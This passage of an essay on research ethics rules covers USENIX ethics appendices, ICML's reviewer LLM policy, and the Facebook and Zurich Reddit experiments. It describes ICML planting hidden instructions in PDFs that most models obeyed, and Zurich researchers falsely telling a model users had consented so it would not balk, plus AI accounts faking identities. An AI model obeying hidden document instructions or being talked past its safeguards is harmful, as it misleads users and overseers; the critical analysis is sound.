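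Combining the two sources shows that the rejection rate fell by more than half within months. If the 245 papers rejected in the first cycle were more than 20% of its submissions, that cycle had fewer than 1,225. The second must then have had more than 1,160, so its 105 rejections were at most about 9%. By then, authors had heard about the first cycle and the organisers had spelled out where the section should go. The figures show that authors learned to include an ethics section, but they don't measure how much thought went into it.

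The organisers asked for more in 2026, when each paper needed, by default, a one-page appendix with a stakeholder analysis. Following steps set out by USENIX, authors identify everyone the research could affect, including their own team and society at large. For each group, they consider the principles in *The Menlo Report* and look for both tangible harms, such as financial loss, and violations of rights that leave no visible damage. They then describe what they did to reduce the harms and which ones remain. Finally, they explain why they decided to do the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

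The guidelines also advise authors to consider ethics as early as possible, and warn them against making a decision first and then looking for an argument to support it. Approval by an institutional review board isn't enough, because the board may not understand security research. Under the guidelines, it is unethical for researchers to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write up how others could avoid it. This last rule is aimed at ethics sections written afterwards to excuse a study.

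However, the penalties still mostly concerned the form of the ethics appendix. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named. The new requirement also prompted *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), which suggests that authors needed help with stakeholder analysis.

In July 2026 the organisers reversed the rule. Under USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)". Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and papers can still be rejected on ethical grounds. Authors who don't discuss ethics adequately may have to supply more information. The organisers expect most studies to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, which would leave more effort for studies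 with new or serious risks.

This rule is more proportionate, and an author who forgets the appendix no longer loses a year's work. But it relies on researchers recognising when their own study is risky. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that the papers with the most ethical problems come from authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". A mandatory section at least makes those authors consider whether their work raises ethical issues.

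The organisers didn't relax all their rules. For 2027 they kept the mandatory open science appendix, which lists the data and code behind a paper, and they treat invented references as academic misconduct. A chair can check both by following a link or running a program.

### What security researchers think of the rules

Hantke and colleagues published the most detailed study of these rules at CCS in November 2026. They read 99 calls for papers that the four conferences issued from 1998 to 2025, 12 messages from USENIX programme chairs and 37 review forms. Two researchers independently marked every passage about ethics and agreed on almost 97% of them. The team then interviewed ten senior members of the field, most of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee, and ten junior researchers. They also searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for words related to ethics, which were largely absent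 until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of accepted papers by 2024.

Ethics guidance can take years to reach calls for papers. *The Menlo Report* appeared in 2012, but none of the four programme committees mentioned it in a call for papers until 2022. By 2025, three had.

The interviewees generally thought that conferences must be able to reject unethical work, even if the results are impressive, but only after the authors have had a chance to respond. They distinguished problems that authors can still fix from those they can't. A team that hasn't told a company about a flaw can often do so while the paper is under review, but rejecting a paper doesn't help participants who have already been treated badly.

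Interviewees had mixed opinions of mandatory ethics sections, but more than half said that writing one helps them reflect. One recalled thinking more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that experience as a baseline for new papers. This is the study's best evidence that a rule applied at the end of one project can affect the start of the next, but it is only one person's recollection. People who agree to an interview about ethics also probably care about it more than most.

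Two junior researchers, by contrast, admitted doing the minimum, such as copying text from earlier papers or having a language model write the ethics section. A senior interviewee compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse their passwords. Another senior interviewee thought weak sections were a transitional problem that reviewers could correct with comments.

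Language models make minimal compliance a bigger problem than it was in 2020. Authors used to need at least an hour to invent plausible stakeholders and mitigations, and they might do some real thinking in the process. A model can now write a fluent page in seconds, so reviewers can no longer take a well-written section as a sign of effort. They could instead ask about decisions that leave a record, such as when the team contacted a vendor, what it changed after a pilot study, or which experiment it decided not to run. A model could invent those answers too, but an author who submitted them would be lying about facts, which is riskier than padding a paragraph.

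Hantke and colleagues still recommend an ethics section for every paper, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer four questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could then certify that their paper needs no further discussion. The researchers finished their interviews in January 2026, before USENIX made its section optional, so they could not ask about the change.

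Interviewees also want conferences to adopt common ethics standards. One knew of a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Interviewees also complained that the rules change every year, and USENIX has since changed its rules again. These changes make it harder for researchers to plan a project around the rules they will face at submission, which is the main way those rules can influence the start of a project.

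### A narrow rule at ICML

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) enforced rules on reviewers' use of language models. Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should use these models, and some authors don't want anyone to enter their unpublished papers into one. After two surveys in November 2025, the organisers adopted two policies, which ICML's *LLM Policy* presents as a way to balance these preferences. Policy A barred reviewers from using language models at all. Policy B let them use the models to help understand a paper and to polish their reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

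The organisers then tested whether the Policy A reviewers had kept their word. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each submission, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from a model. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001.

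The organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, for which 506 people had used a model after agreeing not to. They deleted these reviews and removed from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had used a model for more than half of theirs. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who review in connection with a submission of their own. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 people, about 2% of all submissions. Some of the people involved wrote in to accept responsibility.

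The organisers could act firmly because the question was simple and factual, and because every reviewer concerned had explicitly accepted the rule. NeurIPS ethics reviewers are not in that position when they decide whether an author thought hard enough about surveillance. The penalty was also credible because ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that reviewers who broke the policy could lose every submission they had authored or co-authored.

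The rule protected a promise to authors, which is worth protecting, but it was too narrow to do much for the quality of reviewing. It allowed a reviewer to write two careless lines by hand but prohibited one who had read a paper closely from having a model write up their notes. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they made no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Co-authors on the 497 papers also suffered for something that only one member of their team may have done.

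The method caught reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the answer, and most models followed the hidden instruction in over 80% of the organisers' trials. It won't work as well again, because reviewers who know about it can retype the abstract or delete the odd phrases, and the organisers concede that it is easy to get around. ICLR's check for invented references is more durable, because an author who knows about it can pass only by citing papers that exist.

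### Review before the work starts

Conferences review the ethics of a project late, but review at the funding stage happens early, as with Stanford's Ethics and Society Review of AI grant proposals. In 2021 Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, reported on its first year, when the panel handled 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the lack of a role for affected people in the research plan, possible misuse, and whose data the project would use. Researchers can address all of these before a project begins. At that stage, recruiting different partners or collecting different data takes little more than rewriting the plan, whereas after two years of work the same changes might mean starting again.

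More than half of the surveyed Stanford researchers said that ethics review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through the process again. Many also wanted more help with thinking about ethics, which suggests that the panel's questions were new to them. No conference appears to have asked its authors whether review had a similar effect on their projects.

The review still has gaps. The panel evaluates a plan, but AI projects often change once the first experiments fail. It also reviews only projects that seek the institute's funding. Stanford can run the process because a single funder receives a manageable number of proposals and the panel can talk to each team.

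Some junior security researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult an ethics committee while planning a study. Two senior interviewees remembered a voluntary service that offered this, but it closed because few people used it. A voluntary service may also miss the projects that most need advice, because researchers who haven't noticed an ethical issue wouldn't ask for help. Stanford's review reaches these researchers because they want the grant.

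In 2024, Hantke and other security researchers suggested pre-registration as a way to move compulsory ethics review earlier. Under pre-registration, which medical researchers and social scientists already use, a team files its plan before collecting any data. If a conference required this for experiments on live systems, reviewers could compare the plan with the finished paper, and authors could no longer invent their reasoning afterwards. Pre-registration would suit a planned scan of a million web servers better than a search for unknown software flaws, where the team can't predict what it will find. It would also protect people only if someone read the plan before the study started.

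In the same year, Alexandra Dirksen and colleagues proposed federated review boards to do that reading. Many institutions have no ethics board, and many existing boards lack people who understand security research. Boards that work together across institutions could share the few experts available and give more consistent answers. Finding enough reviewers would be difficult. If two reviewers each spent two hours on a plan for every one of the 2,385 papers submitted to USENIX Security 2025, the work would take about 9,500 hours, or more than five people working full time for a year. If only 22% of the projects needed review, roughly the share of papers in 2024 that mentioned ethics, the total would fall to about 2,100 hours, but someone would still have to decide which projects needed it.

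Hantke and colleagues asked interviewees to rate several proposals from 1 to 5. A single ethics committee for all four conferences scored 4.00, and adding outside ethics experts to the existing committees scored 4.60. The researchers had told interviewees to ignore feasibility, so these scores are probably inflated. Even supporters of a single committee worried about who would pay for it and whom it would answer to, since different organisations run the conferences. Some interviewees preferred a joint body that would set common policies and leave individual cases to each conference. Adding outside experts is easier, and USENIX Security did so in 2025 by pairing philosophers with technical reviewers.

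A conference could also reward early ethics review without conducting it. Two senior interviewees thought that authors who submitted their ethics board's documents with the paper might face fewer questions later. Organisers could treat any dated review by people outside the team the same way, and look more closely at risky studies that had none. This would give researchers a reason to seek advice while they could still act on it. A board's approval would still be only one piece of evidence, since boards can misjudge a study, as happened with the Linux kernel experiment.

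## Research on internet users without consent: Facebook and Reddit

Two university review boards each learned of a well-known experiment on people who had not agreed to take part, and neither stopped it. In 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of almost 690,000 people to find out whether emotions spread online. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with Reddit users under invented identities.

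### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Facebook's news feed shows users only some of what their friends post. A ranking program chooses the posts, and Facebook often tests changes to the program. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported one such test, which ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University.

The test covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of emotional words. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, a post of the targeted type had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, although it stayed visible on the page of the friend who wrote it. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

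The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose slightly. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. These effects were tiny. Users wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect amounted to one fewer positive word for every five people.

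Tiny average effects can matter in an experiment this large. Suppose mood shifted as much as word use did, by 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ), and 5% of the 155,000 people in one group would have had a very bad week anyway. If moods follow a bell curve, the experiment would have given about 320 more people a very bad week. Nobody knows whether this happened, because the researchers counted words and did not measure mood.

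Facebook did not ask these users for permission. Kramer and colleagues wrote that everyone accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy when opening an account, and that this constituted informed consent. But someone who accepts general terms doesn't learn that an experiment will take place and has no chance to decline it.

Cornell's IRB did not review the study. It decided that the project was outside Cornell's programme for protecting research participants because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. By their own account, all three authors designed the research, but only Kramer ran the experiment and analysed the data. The board might have decided differently if it had given more weight to who designed the study.

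The paper appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, which requires authors to follow the Common Rule. After complaints about consent, editor-in-chief Verma published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* in July 2014. He explained that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not bar the authors from using the data. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out, but he did not retract the paper.

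Professional guidance was of little help. *The Menlo Report* and the second version of the AoIR guidelines both appeared in 2012, after the experiment. By the time PNAS received the paper in October 2013, the authors could have read both, but it was too late to ask participants for consent. AoIR's 2002 guidelines advised researchers to check what a site promises in its policies, but this would have led the authors to Facebook's Data Use Policy, which they took as permission.

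### Where the rules on human subjects stop

The Common Rule covers only research on human subjects, and mainly research with federal funding. Facebook's experiment intervened in people's lives, but a company funded and ran it. Studies that only copy public posts often don't count as human subjects research under the rule, because the researchers don't interact with anyone and the posts aren't private. Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford argued in 2016 that rules designed for biomedicine fit data research badly for reasons like these.

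Together, these two limits can also leave a study without any review. A company can run an experiment that no board has to approve, then share the results with university researchers. The university's board considers only the use of existing data, although the ethical problem arose when the company collected them.

Few published studies of public posts mention review by an ethics board. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of Reddit studies mentioned a term such as "institutional review board", though some of the others may have been reviewed. Minna Lyons, a lecturer at Liverpool John Moores University, and her colleagues had ethical approval for a paper but retracted it after complaints that it had distressed the community they wrote about.

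American rules did not govern the Zurich study. The researchers took their plan to a committee, but it could only advise them.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView has almost four million users. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. The experimenters posted replies without disclosing that AI had written them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count 34 accounts and more than 1,500 comments in the experiment.

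The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. The first came from AI models that saw only the post. The second came from models that also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. In every case the models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose among them, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

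The accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's moderators listed these examples when they made the experiment public in CMV Mod Team's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity in the first person, though some of these claims were as mild as working in tech. If a researcher checked every comment, the team let hundreds of false personal claims through.

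The team also falsely told the model it used to guess users' characteristics that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes these instructions. The researchers may have expected the model to refuse without this claim.

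### What the committee advised and what the team did

A researcher then employed by the University of Zurich presented the plan to the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It was the only one of four proposed studies to use AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the team justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university says such recommendations are not legally binding.

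The lead researcher left the university that September and then started the experiment. The team told no participants in advance and knowingly broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. According to the moderators, the committee had considered arguments based on people's values, but the team switched to personalised arguments and a specially trained model without asking the committee again. The team still wrote in its draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. This supports Ladd's worry that people point to an ethics procedure as proof that their conduct is ethical.

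The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, apologise publicly, review how the study was approved, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before experimenting on users. The chair of the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would coordinate with communities in future. The committee could not legally block publication, and the university thought doing so would be disproportionate because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal.

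The moderators disclosed the experiment to the forum on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and promised never to use the data again, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Public anger, not the ethics committee, stopped the publication they had defended a few weeks earlier.

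The university said that none of its researchers or students had worked on the project while it was running, so responsibility lay with the team. That claim is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the principal investigator was someone other than the lead researcher. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

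The researchers stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals and the university protected their privacy. Without their names, ACM could not have disciplined any of them, even if one was a member.

Reddit's own rules had the most effect during the experiment. Research Live reports that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, without knowing they belonged to researchers. Reddit later said it was increasing its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

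| Case | Text | What it covered | Who used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Data Use Policy | Terms that users accept with an account | The authors, as evidence of consent | Criticism after publication |
| Facebook | Common Rule | Consent and a chance to opt out in most studies | The journal, before and after publication | Expression of concern |
| Zurich | Ethics committee's opinion | Better justification, information for participants, respect for platform rules | The researchers, who had it before they began | Formal warning after the moderators complained |
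| Zurich | Forum rules | No undisclosed AI comments | The researchers, who broke them knowingly | Locked comments and a complaint |
| Zurich | Reddit's site-wide rules | No misleading impersonation | Reddit, during and after the experiment | Banned accounts and legal demands |
| Zurich | AoIR guidelines 3.0 | Questions about consent and vulnerable people | Critics, afterwards | No penalty |
| Zurich | ACM code | Avoiding harm, and consent for new uses of personal data | Apparently nobody | No penalty |

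### Whether the knowledge justified the method

The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study "unfeasible", and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They wrote that paid participants in earlier experiments knew someone was observing them, so the results might not apply to real debates. They also thought their findings could help sites such as Reddit protect users from malicious AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

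Ethics committees sometimes waive the requirement for consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives the conditions for doing so. The risks should be no greater than those of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the waiver. Researchers must also tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Those who work in a community also need permission from the people who look after it, just as they would ask a school's administration before running a study there. Hurst thinks Reddit's moderators have that role.

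The Zurich study fails at least the first condition. Hurst says that having the AI pose as a trauma therapist would probably have ruled out a low-risk rating, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She adds that she might not have foreseen this had she been on the committee. Changes to a study can create risks that nobody considered in the first review, which is a good reason to make researchers return to a committee when they change their plans.

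The research question could probably also have been studied with people who had consented. Misinformation researchers already knew how to hide a study's exact purpose from people who had agreed to take part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) applies this approach to AI. Participants learned at the start that they might see persuasive information, and the team set up instant alerts for unsafe exchanges. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to conversations without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI.

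People who know that they are in a study may be more guarded than forum users, so these designs only partly answer the Zurich team's objection. The eight-week experiment found little effect, but this doesn't refute the Zurich results. Users award a delta for a good argument at the time, while changing political views may take much more. Both later experiments show that researchers can study covert persuasion with consent, though it remains unclear how much realism they lose.

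In the Zurich study, users awarded deltas, which mark a changed view, to 16.8% of the AI replies written from the post alone, compared with 2.7% of human replies. That rate was higher than those of about 96% of the forum's most experienced debaters. However, the team dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts it had answered because they were later deleted, which could have distorted the rates.

Replies that used guessed personal details earned deltas 18.0% of the time, 1.2 percentage points more than replies without them. If the 478 remaining posts were split evenly among the three groups, the data are consistent with personal details lowering that rate by about 7 points or raising it by more than 9. The most intrusive part of the experiment therefore didn't show whether personal details make AI more persuasive.

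Some researchers still run experiments on Reddit without consent but reduce the deception. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), human and bot accounts gave awards to users and stated this purpose in their profiles. The team planned to explain the experiment in a public Reddit post when the paper was published, because it thought users would not remember an individual award. An unexpected award is much less likely to hurt someone than a false story of abuse, but many participants will probably never see the explanation.

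### What other researchers said

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Zurich study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell was concerned about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are debating other people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports both reactions and quotes a moderator who said the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, objected that the researchers had broken the rules on which the community's trust depended, and he doubted the quality of the science.

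The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an international network that defends research on technology companies, called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). It asked review boards, journals and peer reviewers to be more vigilant, and recommended AoIR's third set of guidelines to researchers who had doubts. AoIR does not appear to have issued a statement on the case.

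An article in a magazine of ACM's SIGCHI group discussed the case in July 2025. According to *The Ethics of Consent* (2025), the group's research community had already examined online research without explicit consent, the use of bots in field experiments and how to inform many participants afterwards. The Zurich researchers could therefore have found advice on most of their problems before they started.

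### Would a ban or a set of questions have stopped the study?

The Zurich researchers knew that the forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and their ethics committee had advised them to obey the platform's rules. Another ban in a professional code would have made no difference unless someone could enforce it before the experiment started. The committee could have done this by making its approval depend on the moderators' permission. The moderators say they would have refused, so the team would have had to choose another design or go ahead without approval.

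The lead researcher's departure from the university would still have been a problem, because a committee has little power over someone who no longer works there. Journals and conferences could penalize such researchers by refusing papers based on experiments that broke a community's rules. Researchers who expect to publish anyway have little reason to ask permission, and the moderators made a similar argument when they asked the university to prevent publication.

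AoIR's questions would probably not have stopped the team either, because the researchers knew what forum members expected, admitted that they were breaking the rules, and decided that the knowledge was worth it. The questions might have helped more when the team switched to personalised arguments. Under the third version of AoIR's guidelines, researchers should reconsider ethics at each stage, and if the team had done so then, they might have noticed that a survivor of abuse could end up confiding in an invented survivor.

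A ban would also need careful wording, because a rule against all undisclosed deception would prohibit the two experiments in which people consented without knowing when they were dealing with AI. A narrower rule could prohibit researchers from deceiving people who have not agreed to take part, unless an independent committee and the community's representatives both approve. That rule would have covered the Zurich study and allowed the other two.

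A rule against deception is harder to apply to Facebook's experiment. The company told users nothing false and hid posts from a feed that already left many out, so it could have argued that it had deceived nobody. Asking what users expected would have exposed the problem better, but Facebook didn't have to answer that question. A rule requiring consent or a chance to opt out would have been clearer than either, if it applied to companies.

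The Coalition for Independent Technology Research thinks companies are probably running many more unethical AI experiments than academics, with less oversight. It also warns that companies cite scandals such as Facebook's when they restrict outside researchers' access to data, while continuing to experiment on their own users. Stricter rules for universities alone could therefore leave the public knowing less about what companies do. The coalition wants laws that make experiments on the public transparent, whoever runs them, and points to a Minnesota law on social media manipulation as a possible model.
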